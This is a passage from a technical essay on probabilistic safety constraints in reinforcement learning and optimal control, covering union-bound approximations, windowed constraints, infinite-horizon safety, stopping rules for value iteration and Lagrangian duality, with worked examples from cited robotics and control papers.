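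For each constraint i, let $c_i^+$ be the size of the violation and $c_i^{\max}$ a running average of the largest violation in recent batches of training data. Then

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\cdot \min\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

As the policy improves, $c_i^{\max}$ falls, so a violation of the same size produces a higher δ. For constraints that the robot should never break, such as not knocking its knees or body against something, $p_i^{\max}$ is 1. For the others, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

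Chane-Sane and colleagues chose graded terminations because ending the episode at every violation gave the agent nothing to learn from. Their robot has more than 60 constraint terms, and an untrained policy violates some of them almost immediately. When any violation ended the episode, training produced a total reward of 0. With graded terminations, the reward on flat ground in simulation was 683, and some joint exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A competing constrained method had a reward of 593 and exceeded a torque limit 8% of the time. The new method requires changing only a few lines of a standard algorithm. The trained policy also worked on a real four-legged robot, which climbed stairs and a high platform.

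The rewards must not be negative, since an agent that expects negative rewards gains by terminating early. Even with positive rewards, the objective lets the agent trade safety for task reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the reward per step is constant. Breaking one of the milder constraints at every step, by the largest recent amount, divides the return by about 6 at the start of training and by 34 at the end. But a violation of 1% of that amount gives δ = 0.0025 at the end of training, and repeating it at every step reduces the return by only a fifth, which a gait that earns 25% more reward per step would offset.

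Chane-Sane and colleagues say they aim to limit the discounted share of steps that break a constraint. A share of 0.5% is low, but it doesn't imply a high probability of staying safe. The robot makes 50 decisions per second, so 0.5% is one violating step every four seconds on average. If violating steps were independent, only 8% of ten-second runs would have none. If they cluster, more runs would have none.

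### Staying safe for ever

So far the horizon has been finite, or a discount has made it effectively finite. If the system must stay safe for ever, the chain rule gives an infinite product. With $h_k$ for the hazard at step k,

$$P(\text{safe for ever}) = \prod_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-h_k).$$

When every hazard is below 1, this product is positive if and only if the hazards have a finite sum. If the sum is infinite, the logarithm of the product is minus infinity because $\ln(1-h) \le -h$, so the product is 0. If the sum is finite, the hazards eventually stay below ½, where $\ln(1-h) \ge -2h$. The logarithm of the product is then finite, so the product is positive.

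A trajectory can stay safe for ever with positive probability only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, eventually leads to failure. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. With hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all trajectories stay safe for ever.

If the icy roads went on for ever, Steady's hazard would stay at 0.2 and its safety probability would be 0. Gamble's hazards would start at 0.2, 0.15 and 0.106 and keep falling, because a growing share of the surviving agents would be on the gritted road. These hazards have a finite sum, and the probability of staying safe for ever is 0.5, the chance of getting the gritted road. A positive probability of staying safe for ever usually arises because some trajectories reach a place where nothing can go wrong any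 more.

Many noisy systems have no region where they can stay safe forever, so every policy has an infinite-horizon safety probability of 0. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step then ranks no better than one with a chance of one half. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, their discounted failure probabilities are about 0.0001 and 0.98. A finite horizon would also distinguish them, without giving less weight to later failures within the horizon.

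### When a computation can stop

Even when the transition probabilities are known, an infinite horizon makes the safety probability harder to compute. The standard method, value iteration, starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to it. The result is exact after T applications if the horizon is T steps, but if the horizon is infinite, someone has to decide when to stop.

With a discount factor γ below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property called contraction. The equation therefore has only one bounded solution, and if the last sweep changed no value by more than d, the remaining error is at most γd/(1 − γ). Yun and colleagues prove the contraction for their discounted arrival value.

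Without a discount, the lowest achievable failure probability satisfies

$$f(x) = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}\left[f(X') \mid X = x,\ a\right] \text{ for safe } x, \qquad f(x) = 1 \text{ for unsafe } x.$$

Setting f to 1 everywhere also solves this equation, even if some policy never fails. The right answer is the smallest solution. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) characterises the largest probability of reaching a target in the same way. Value iteration that starts from 0 approaches the smallest solution from below, since after n sweeps it has computed the lowest probability of failing within n steps. But the values can change so slowly that they seem to have converged before they have.

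Suppose that at each step a machine breaks down with probability 4 in 10 million, retires safely with probability 1 in 10 million, and otherwise keeps running. It breaks down before retirement with probability 0.8. The first sweep raises the estimate of this probability from 0 to 0.0000004. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.000001 would stop after this sweep and report almost no risk.

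According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular verification tools worked like this until about a decade earlier, giving only lower bounds and no sound rule for stopping. A safe number of sweeps could be calculated in advance, but a rule that adapts to the problem can stop much sooner. Two groups found such a rule independently. Haddad and Monmege's version, published as *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2018), adds a second sequence that starts from 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two sequences. As *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes the method, it stops when the sequences are less than 2ε apart in every state, so their midpoint is within ε of the true value.

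After one sweep, the bounds for the machine are 0.0000004 and 0.9999999, which shows that the computation has barely begun. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 7.8 million sweeps.

The upper sequence can get stuck if the agent can stay in some region forever. A parked car that may remain parked has a true failure probability of 0, but the equation for staying put is f = f, so an upper bound that starts at 1 never moves. According to the *Monte Carlo Tree Search* paper, the upper bound then often stays at 1, which makes it useless. The algorithm therefore has to handle such regions before it starts. For a safety problem, it can use the graph of possible transitions to find all states from which some policy stays safe with certainty, and set their failure probability to 0. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives computer-checked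 proofs of the method and its preprocessing, and *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) addresses the stopping problem for games.

### What finite data cannot settle

Interval methods need the transition probabilities, and a learner that has to estimate them from experience faces an obstacle that no algorithm can remove. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about infinite trajectories, such as "the system is always safe" or "the robot eventually reaches the dock". They ask which of these goals a learner can achieve with a PAC-MDP guarantee (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Under this guarantee, the learned policy is very likely to be close to the best after a finite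 number of interactions, which depends on the required accuracy and confidence.

They answer that such a guarantee is possible if and only if a finite number of steps always decides whether the goal has been met. "Safe for the first 1,000 steps" meets this condition, but "always safe" does not, because a finite trajectory can show that the system has failed but not that it never will. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Alur and colleagues, proves that the guarantee is impossible for safety requirements in particular.

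A small example shows why more data doesn't help. An agent must choose between two endless roads. One has no risk and the other has a crash probability of p per step, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The probability of staying safe for ever is 1 on the first road and 0 on the second. Suppose the agent can practise for a million steps. If p is one in 100 million, there is a 99% chance that it sees no crash, and then its data are the same whichever road is dangerous. It can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it is certain to crash eventually. However long the agent practises, the same problem occurs if p is small enough.

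With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the wrong road would raise the failure probability by only 0.00001. At that horizon, or with a fixed discount factor below 1, a risk too small for the learner to detect is also too small to matter much. With an infinite horizon and no discount, failure is certain for any p above zero, however small.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns environments about which the learner knows nothing in advance, so it may not apply to a learner with extra knowledge. Suppose the learner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If it tries an action 4,600 times in the same state, it has a 99% chance of seeing any particular transition that can occur. With enough such trials, it can find out which roads carry no risk, at any chosen level of confidence. But the lower bound has to come from knowledge of the system, since no amount of data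 can rule out a rarer transition.

### Arriving somewhere safe

In their June 2026 paper, Yun and colleagues assume much more. The dynamics are known and deterministic, and the system must stay safe for ever from every starting state of interest. They first construct a small "base set" around an equilibrium, together with a simple controller that provably keeps the system inside it. For a drone, the base set might be states close to hovering. Staying safe for ever then reduces to reaching the base set without first entering an unsafe state, which is a task that can finish.

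Let b(x) be 1 in the base set, and let c(x) be 1 in states that are neither unsafe nor in the base set. The discounted safe-arrival value of a policy is the reach-avoid sum of Summers and Lygeros with a discount and no fixed horizon:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^k\left(\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}c(x_i)\right)b(x_k)\right],$$

where β is the discount factor. As before, only the first safe arrival counts.

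With deterministic dynamics, a policy that arrives safely from a given state does so after a fixed number of steps $n$ and has value $\beta^n$, while a policy that doesn't arrive safely has value 0. Any safe policy therefore ranks above any unsafe one, and discounting only affects the ranking among safe policies, where it favours the fastest. This is useful here because arrivals count only within a fixed time limit, and if any policy can arrive safely within that limit, the fastest safe one can.

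With random dynamics, the discount would trade safety for speed. If β = 0.95, a policy that arrives safely with probability 0.9 after 20 steps has a value of 0.32, while one that arrives with probability 0.6 after 2 steps has a value of 0.54. The second policy ranks higher although it is four times as likely not to arrive. As Yun and colleagues remark, their definition extends naturally to random dynamics, but their proofs that discounting preserves feasibility and selects the fastest safe route rely on each trajectory being certain.

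The learned arrival policy serves as a backup. A final layer of the task controller changes each proposed action only as much as needed to ensure that the backup can still bring the system to the base set. In a quadrotor task with a ceiling, the learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one, and the drone's position error was less than half as large. Neither version crossed the ceiling in any test episode. The safety guarantee holds even if the discounted value is inaccurate, because the layer simulates the backup's path from the current state and checks it. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%.

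## Counting unsafe steps instead of unsafe trajectories

The exact conversions need a clock, a safety flag or an episode that ends at the first violation. A common approximation does without any record of the past. It charges the agent 1 for every unsafe step, repeated ones included, so the charge depends only on the current state. The expected total is the expected violation count, which is an ordinary expected sum. (With a fixed horizon, the best action can still depend on the time left, as in any finite-horizon problem.)

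Write M for the violation count of one trajectory and F for the failure probability. M is 0 on a safe trajectory and at least 1 on an unsafe one, so

$$F = P(M \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_{k=0}^{T} P(X_k \text{ unsafe}).$$

This is Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound. It holds however the steps depend on one another. Since safe trajectories add nothing to the count, we can also write

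$$\mathbb{E}[M] = F \cdot \mathbb{E}[M \mid M \ge 1].$$

The count therefore overstates the failure probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a trajectory that fails. On the icy roads, this factor is 0.4/0.36 = 1.11 for Steady and 0.4/0.32 = 1.25 for Gamble. Both policies have a count of 0.4, so the bound shows that each stays safe with probability at least 0.6, but not which is safer.

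### A limit on the count

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, use the bound to replace a joint chance constraint. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if its safety probability is at least 1 − δ, and they prove that the following condition is enough:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[X_k \text{ safe}]\right] \ge T+1-\delta.$$

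There are T + 1 steps from 0 to T, so the condition limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most δ. For a safety probability of 0.95 over 1,000 steps, the condition requires at least 999.95 expected safe steps.

The survey *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) presents the same inequality as a way to split a joint chance constraint into individual ones. The engineer must then decide in advance how much of δ each step may use. A limit on the count of unsafe steps fixes only the total, so the learner can take risks at the steps where they bring the most task reward.

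The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some policies that are safe enough will break it. A failing trajectory has at most T + 1 unsafe steps, so

$$F \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[M] \;\le\; (T+1)\,F.$$

Paternain and colleagues use the right-hand inequality to show that the condition can be met if some policy has a failure probability of at most δ/(T + 1). In the example with 1,000 steps, this limit is 0.00005, compared with δ = 0.05. If violations last only one step, a failure probability of 0.05 is enough.

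Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, examine how much the stricter condition reduces task reward. By the same two inequalities, the best reward under the exact constraint lies between the best reward with a count of at most δ and the best reward with a count of at most (T + 1)δ. For 200 steps and δ = 0.05, these limits are 0.05 and 10 unsafe steps, and the best rewards under them can differ widely.

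Chen and colleagues use this to bound the loss, for a class of policies rich enough to represent any policy. The loss is at most $\hat\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, where $\hat\lambda$ is the multiplier on the count constraint when that constraint is written as an average per step. The multiplier measures how fast the task reward rises when the constraint loosens slightly. If safety is easy to achieve, $\hat\lambda$ is small, and so is the loss. They add that $\hat\lambda$ depends on δ, so a smaller δ does not shrink the bound in proportion.

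### Discounted counts

A continuing task has no last step, and algorithms for such tasks usually discount. Paternain and colleagues therefore prove a second condition, in which T is no longer the length of the task but the period that the guarantee covers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}[X_k \text{ safe}]\right] \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{safe up to } T) \ge 1-\delta.$$

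If every step were safe, the sum would be 1/(1 − γ). The condition therefore limits the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to $\gamma^T\delta$. Every step up to T has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so the expected undiscounted number of unsafe steps up to T is at most δ. By Boole's inequality again, the probability of at least one unsafe step up to T is also at most δ.

The limit tightens quickly as the guaranteed period T grows. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.018 for T = 100 and about two in a million for T = 1,000. If every step has the same probability h of being unsafe, the discounted count is h/(1 − γ), so h can be at most $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T\delta$. This bound is largest when γ = T/(T + 1), where it is roughly δ/(e(T + 1)). Even the best choice of γ therefore makes the limit about 2.7 times as strict as the undiscounted one.

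*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) applies this result to systems that cannot be reset to their starting state between training runs. Its threshold is much lower than the one in the 2019 proof, probably because of a misprint. For γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 0.05, its formula gives 95.02, while the 2019 proof requires 99.98. A policy that is always unsafe for the first four steps and safe afterwards scores 96.06, so it would pass the lower threshold even though every trajectory is unsafe.

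Discounting also weakens the guarantee when the horizon is finite. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, charge 1 − δ/(T + 1) for an unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for a safe one, and require the expected discounted total to be at most 0. Without a discount, this is the limit on the count from before. With a discount, the guaranteed bound on the failure probability rises from δ to δκ, where

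$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

For T = 500, κ is 1.3 at γ = 0.999 but 30 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a nominal failure probability of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the actual failure probability is at most 0.30. Dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ restores the original guarantee and makes the constraint stricter.

### Isolated violations and long ones

The bound is tight when violations are rare and isolated. If each of 1,000 independent steps is unsafe with probability 0.00005, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05 and the true failure probability is 0.0488.

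The expected number of unsafe steps is a loose bound on the probability of an unsafe trajectory when unsafe steps cluster, because one failure that lasts 20 steps counts as 20. Suppose one policy has a single unsafe step in 10% of its trajectories, and another has 20 unsafe steps in 1% of its trajectories. Their expected counts are 0.1 and 0.2, so the first policy scores better even though it fails ten times as often. The order would be the same if both policies failed a thousand times less often.

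Ending the episode at the first violation removes the error, because M is then at most 1, as long as the reward scheme penalises unsafe steps instead of rewarding safe ones.

In 2015, Ono and colleagues used Boole's inequality in a dynamic programming method for risk-aware space exploration. Schmid and colleagues compare that method with their own, which uses the safety flag. Both add a penalty λ to the task cost, but Ono's method adds it at every unsafe step and Schmid's only once per trajectory. Like the repeated penalty of Sootla and colleagues, the per-step penalty can penalise early failures more than late ones, and raising λ does not fix this.

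Schmid and colleagues compared the two penalties on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed for 20 steps. The controller chooses only its direction, and random disturbances push it off course. They tuned λ separately for each method until both had a safety probability of 0.9. The average task cost was 7,580 with the per-step penalty and 7,260 with the single penalty. After straying into the forbidden area, the vehicle with the per-step penalty left as fast as it could, while the one with the single penalty drove on through it towards the states with the lowest task cost.

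The gap was much larger in a second layout, where the lowest-cost states were themselves unsafe. For a required safety probability of only 0.1, Ono's method found a policy with a cost of 4,113. When Schmid and colleagues kept the per-step penalty but checked the constraint with the exact probability, the cost fell to 3,330. With the single penalty, it was 1,522. So the bound both rejected policies that were safe enough and steered the search towards policies with higher costs.

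The third test is a fishery that must keep its stock above 13 units for 100 steps with probability 0.75. Under Boole's bound, no policy met the requirement. With the exact check, the catch was 121.69 units under the per-step penalty and 130.13 under the single penalty. A stock that falls below 13 almost never recovers, so an early collapse incurs the per-step penalty at every remaining step. The per-step penalty therefore produces a policy that fishes cautiously until near the end and then deliberately crashes the stock, when few steps remain to be penalised.

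The count has one advantage over the exact probability because it also penalises unsafe steps after the first. Schmid and colleagues point out that their own policy has no incentive to return to safety once the flag is 0, which they call controversial for many applications. If every unsafe step does further damage, as with exposure to radiation, the count may be the better objective.

### Counting safe windows

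Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for a compromise between the count and the exact probability, whose gradient is hard to estimate over long episodes. Instead of single steps, they count windows of N + 1 consecutive steps, and a window counts as safe only if all its steps are. Their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=N}^{T}\;\prod_{u=k-N}^{k}\mathbf{1}[X_u \text{ safe}]\right] \ge T+1-N-\delta.$$

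Let B be the number of windows that contain an unsafe step. There are T + 1 − N windows, so the constraint is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[B] \le \delta$. Every step belongs to at least one window, so B is at least 1 on every unsafe trajectory. Hence $F \le \mathbb{E}[B] \le \delta$, and the threshold is sufficient.

With N = 0, each window is a single step, and the constraint is the limit on the violation count. With N = T, there is only one window, and the constraint is the exact one, that the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − δ.

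In between, the bound does not tighten steadily. A single unsafe step in the middle of a long trajectory makes N + 1 windows unsafe, so for N = 5, B is 6 while the violation count is 1. B is at least as large as M on every trajectory with at most T + 1 − N unsafe steps. If no window is safe, B is T + 1 − N, which is at least M by assumption. Otherwise, each run of r safe steps with r > N contains r − N safe windows, so there are at least N fewer safe windows than safe steps. Subtracting these from the total numbers of windows and steps gives B ≥ M. For 200 steps and N = 5, the windowed constraint is therefore stricter than the plain count unless some trajectories are unsafe at almost every step.

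However, windows can improve the ranking of policies, because they reduce the difference between long and short violations. With N = 5, a 20-step violation in mid-trajectory makes 25 windows unsafe and a one-step violation makes 6 unsafe, so the ratio is about 4, compared with 20 when counting steps. The expected number of unsafe windows is now 0.25 for the policy with long violations in 1% of trajectories and 0.6 for the one with short violations in 10%, so the policy with fewer unsafe trajectories correctly ranks as safer.

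Counting windows also distinguishes the icy roads. If we include the riskless first move as a step, N = 1 gives two windows. The first contains an unsafe step with probability 0.2 under both policies. The second contains one with the full failure probability, which is 0.36 for Steady and 0.32 for Gamble. The totals are therefore 0.56 for Steady and 0.52 for Gamble. Both are further from the true failure probabilities than the earlier 0.4, but Gamble now has the lower total.

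The reward for a window depends on the previous N steps as well as the current one, so the state must include a counter of consecutive safe steps before the current one, capped at N. The reward is 1 if the counter equals N and the current state is safe. For N = 5, the counter has six possible values. For N = T, it runs through the whole episode and serves as both the clock and the flag.

Chen and Paternain tested N = 5 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The agents are a ball moved by a force and a car with steering. In Run, they have to travel down a corridor without crossing its boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, they move around a circle that extends beyond the permitted zone. In Reach, they collect goals among obstacles. Episodes last 200 steps, and the required safety probability is 0.95. The states listed in the paper contain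 positions and velocities but no counter.

The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, except for the car in Reach, which was trained with TD3, an actor-critic method. During training, the weight on the safety reward rose or fell depending on whether whole trajectories were safe often enough, so the threshold T + 1 − N − δ was not used. The table gives the task return, followed by the share of safe trajectories.

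| Task | No safety reward | Count (N = 0) | Windows (N = 5) | Whole trajectory (N = T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Run | 1,335.5; 0.00 | 373.8; 0.60 | 379.9; 0.87 | 3.1; 0.61 |
| Ball, Circle | 204.0; 0.17 | 103.3; 0.63 | 142.9; 0.84 | 18.1; 0.81 |
| Ball, Reach | 6.33; 0.32 | 0.93; 0.66 | 1.48; 0.80 | −0.66; 0.76 |
| Car, Run | 515.7; 0.00 | 240.7; 0.56 | 230.3; 0.88 | 71.2; 0.87 |
| Car, Circle | 86.1; 0.55 | 54.9; 0.75 | 63.7; 0.82 | 26.9; 0.96 |
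| Car, Reach | 4.46; 0.71 | 1.18; 0.89 | 1.69; 0.88 | 0.01; 0.97 |

In four of the six tasks, windows gave both a higher return and more safe trajectories than the count. The paper reports this for all six, but its table shows a slightly lower return for the car in Run and a slightly lower safety rate for the car in Reach. The windowed method never reached a safety rate of 0.95. Only the exact reward did, in two of the car's tasks, where its returns were low. The experiments used only one intermediate window length, so they don't show how sensitive the results are to N.

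For their work on real robots, Mestres and colleagues returned to the plain count, but found that the exact indicator tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse. Their version discounts later steps and gives safe states near the boundary less credit than states well inside it. The reduced credit can only raise the cost, so the bound still holds.

They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl within posture limits, such as keeping its base at least 0.67 m high while walking. Each episode lasted ten seconds, or 500 decisions. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which estimates the probability of failure rather than the number of unsafe steps. In walking, their method had a far lower share than PPO trained on task reward alone, and about the same task reward. In squatting, PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about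 as well as their method, but only when the penalty had a suitable weight, which they saw no way to choose in advance.

The trained policies ran on the physical humanoid without further training, and a small drone trained in the same way avoided moving obstacles. The experiments did not satisfy all of the theory's assumptions, such as the number of trajectories needed per update. Mestres and colleagues also describe their probabilistic guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed.

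## Maximising task reward under a limit on the failure probability

A drone that only has to stay safe can stay on the ground. Engineers usually want a controller that does a task well and fails with at most some stated probability δ. The first-violation cost makes this a standard problem, because it turns the failure probability F into an expected sum, like the task return. A Markov decision process with one expected sum to maximise and a limit on another is called a constrained Markov decision process, and the joint chance constraint becomes

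$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\,\xi_{t-1}\right] \le \delta,$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $c_t$ is 1 at an unsafe step, and $\xi_{t-1}$ is the safety flag.

A multiplier λ ≥ 0 moves the limit into the objective, so the agent maximises the expected sum of $r_t - \lambda\, c_t\,\xi_{t-1}$, plus a constant λδ that doesn't affect the choice of policy. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent receives a single penalty of λ, at its first violation. The remaining problem is to find the right λ.

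### The price of a failure

Most of the work on this problem comes from control theory, where the aim is to minimise an expected task cost C. The objective is then C + λ(F − δ), where F is the failure probability, δ is its limit and λ is the penalty for a failure. At λ = 50, the best policy has an extra percentage point of failure probability only if that reduces the expected task cost by at least 0.5.

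Schmid and colleagues (2023) prove that raising λ never makes the best policy less safe or lowers its cost. To show the safety part, let (C, F) belong to the best policy at λ and (C′, F′) to the best policy at a higher λ′. Because each policy is best at its own λ, C + λF ≤ C′ + λF′ and C′ + λ′F′ ≤ C + λ′F. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(F′ − F) ≤ 0, so F′ ≤ F.

Bisection can therefore find the right λ: try a value, compute the best policy and its failure probability, and halve the interval. The search needs an initial upper bound on λ. If the safest policy has a cost of 100 and fails with probability 0.02, the lowest possible cost is 40, and δ is 0.05, then λ = (100 − 40)/(0.05 − 0.02) = 2,000 is high enough. To be optimal with this λ, a policy that fails with probability above δ would need a cost more than 60 below the safest policy's, and no policy has a cost that low.

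Each halving also halves a bound on how far the resulting cost is from the best possible cost. In this example, the bound is about 0.0005 after 20 steps. Each step requires solving the problem again, but only for trajectories that are still safe. Once the flag is 0, λ has no further effect, so the algorithm computes that part of the policy once and reuses it.

In the layout where the lowest-cost states were unsafe, Schmid and colleagues' method took 20 steps to find a policy with a safety probability of 0.6 and a cost of 4,122. The method based on Boole's inequality found one with a cost of 5,822.

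### An optimum that needs a coin toss

Sometimes no λ gives the right policy. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision, which we can picture as a courier choosing at the start of a round whether to try it or give up. Giving up has a cost of 0 and always counts as a failure. Trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. The required safety probability is 0.25, so δ = 0.75.

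Let q be the probability that the courier tries. The expected cost is q and the safety probability is q/2. Among the policies that are safe enough, the one with the lowest expected cost has q = 0.5, so the courier must decide at random whether to try, with equal chances.

| Policy | Expected cost | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always give up | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always try | 1 | 0.5 |

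With a multiplier, the objective is

$$L(q,\lambda) = q + \lambda\left(0.25 - \frac{q}{2}\right) = 0.25\,\lambda + q\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

L is smallest at q = 0 when λ < 2 and at q = 1 when λ > 2. At λ = 2, the coefficient of q is 0, so L is 0.5 for every policy, and an algorithm that minimises L may return any of the three policies in the table. One of them breaks the limit, one has twice the necessary cost, and only the coin toss is optimal.

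The multiplier still gives the correct cost. Minimising L over policies leaves a function of λ alone, called the dual function. Any policy within the limit makes the term with λ zero or negative, so the dual function never exceeds the best cost within the limit, which is called weak duality. Here the dual function is 0.25λ up to λ = 2 and 1 − 0.25λ after that. Its maximum is 0.5, the cost of the coin toss. Strong duality holds when this maximum equals the best cost within the limit. It fails here if randomising is forbidden, because the lowest-cost deterministic policy within the limit has a cost of 1.

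If we plot every policy by its cost and safety probability, minimising C + λF finds the points furthest in a direction set by λ, so no λ can reach a policy inside an inward dent in the set of points. But a controller can pick one of two policies at random before the first step and keep to it for the whole run. Its cost and safety probability are then averages of the two policies' values, so its point lies on the line between theirs. Such mixed policies fill every dent, which is why strong duality holds for them. Schmid and colleagues (2023) prove that mixing two deterministic policies is always enough.

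Bisection supplies the two policies, one from just below the right λ and one from just above. If their safety probabilities are $V_{\text{low}}$ and $V_{\text{high}}$ and the required one is α = 1 − δ, the controller should choose the safer policy with probability

$$p = \frac{\alpha - V_{\text{low}}}{V_{\text{high}} - V_{\text{low}}}.$$

For the courier, this is (0.25 − 0)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.5.

A mixture meets the limit on average over many runs, but an individual run can be much riskier. Suppose α = 0.9 and the two policies have safety probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6. Then p, the probability of choosing the safer policy, is about 0.86, and about one run in seven uses a policy that fails 40% of the time. This may be acceptable for a fleet of delivery robots, but a passenger might refuse to ride if they knew the riskier policy had been chosen. Schmid and colleagues say the formulation suits systems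 that return to the same starting state and repeat the task indefinitely.

If the boundary of the set of points has no flat stretch at the limit, a single deterministic policy is optimal, so the coin is unnecessary.

### A discounted cost with an undiscounted risk

The 2023 method needs a fixed horizon. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) minimise a task cost discounted by γ while requiring the system to stay safe for ever with probability at least 1 − ε. They discount only the cost, because discounting the risk too would give late failures too little weight.

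The two then fall out of step. With γ = 0.95, a cost saving 50 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08, while a failure at that step still counts in full. The best trade-off between cost and risk therefore depends on the time, even though the system itself does not change. Cordiano and colleagues add three variables to the state:

- the safety flag ξ
- a variable ψ, equal to 1 only at the first violation
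- a number φ, which starts at 1 and shrinks by the factor γ at every step.

Each step adds φ times the task cost, plus λψ, to the objective. This sum needs no discount, so standard dynamic programming applies. In units of the current task cost, the penalty for a failure is λ/φ, which grows over time.

An infinite horizon also raises the question of whether any policy can meet the limit, since the risk of a first violation has to shrink towards zero fast enough. One might expect this to rule out noise without an upper bound, such as normally distributed noise, since a large enough push can always come. Cordiano and colleagues show that it does not. Suppose a policy makes the state's mean squared distance from the origin shrink geometrically, so that at step t it is at most $c\rho^t \|x_0\|^2$ with ρ < 1, and suppose every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least a. By Markov's inequality,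 the probability of being unsafe at step t is at most $c\rho^t\|x_0\|^2/a$. Summing over all steps gives a sufficient condition:

$$\frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a\,(1-\rho)} \le \varepsilon.$$

With c = 1, ρ = 0.9, a = 100 and a starting distance of 1, the left-hand side is 0.1. The condition only helps if the disturbances die away, for instance because they are proportional to the state. With normally distributed noise of constant strength, the mean squared distance never goes to zero.

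Dual ascent chooses λ. It starts at λ = 0, computes the best policy, and then changes λ in proportion to that policy's failure probability minus ε, keeping λ at or above 0. The step sizes shrink over time. Training a neural network that takes λ as an input avoids solving a new problem for every λ. A second network learns the cost after a violation, when only the task cost matters.

The test system is a simulated vehicle that moves at a constant speed of 0.8 and has to reach the origin from the far side of a wide rectangular obstacle. Random pushes of up to 0.3 in each direction disturb it, and its probability of hitting the obstacle must be at most 0.1. With the trained networks steering, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs from the main starting point, at an average cost of 528.3. The comparison method replans at every step, looking six steps ahead and requiring 25 sampled futures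 to be safe. With this method, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 17% of runs, at an average cost of 672.0. Each decision took an average of 2.94 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the trained networks.

Cordiano and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to shortcuts, because their vehicle drives straight through the obstacle after hitting it. Shortcuts can explain only a small part of the difference, since even if the 4.5% of runs with a collision had zero cost, the others would have averaged 553. The rival method was also at a disadvantage because its solver often reached a ten-second limit near the obstacle, and the method steered through a fixed intermediate point because six steps were too few to find a way round.

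They also tried 185 starting points, with 500 runs from each. The measured failure rate was within the limit at 168 of them. It was between 0.1 and 0.2 at 11, and higher at the remaining 6, reaching 0.71 at worst.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Cordiano and colleagues claim that dual ascent converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit, with no need for mixing. The courier's problem is a counterexample, since no deterministic policy for it is both optimal and within the limit.

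We run dual ascent on it with ε = 0.75 and step sizes 4, 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, which meet the paper's conditions. Giving up fails with probability 1, so it raises λ by a quarter of the step size. Trying fails with probability 0.5, so it lowers λ by a quarter of the step size.

| Iteration | λ | Best policy | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | give up | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | give up | 1 |
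| 3 | 1.5 | give up | 1 |
| 4 | 1.83 | give up | 1 |
| 5 | 2.08 | try | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.88 | give up | 1 |
| 7 | 2.05 | try | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.91 | give up | 1 |

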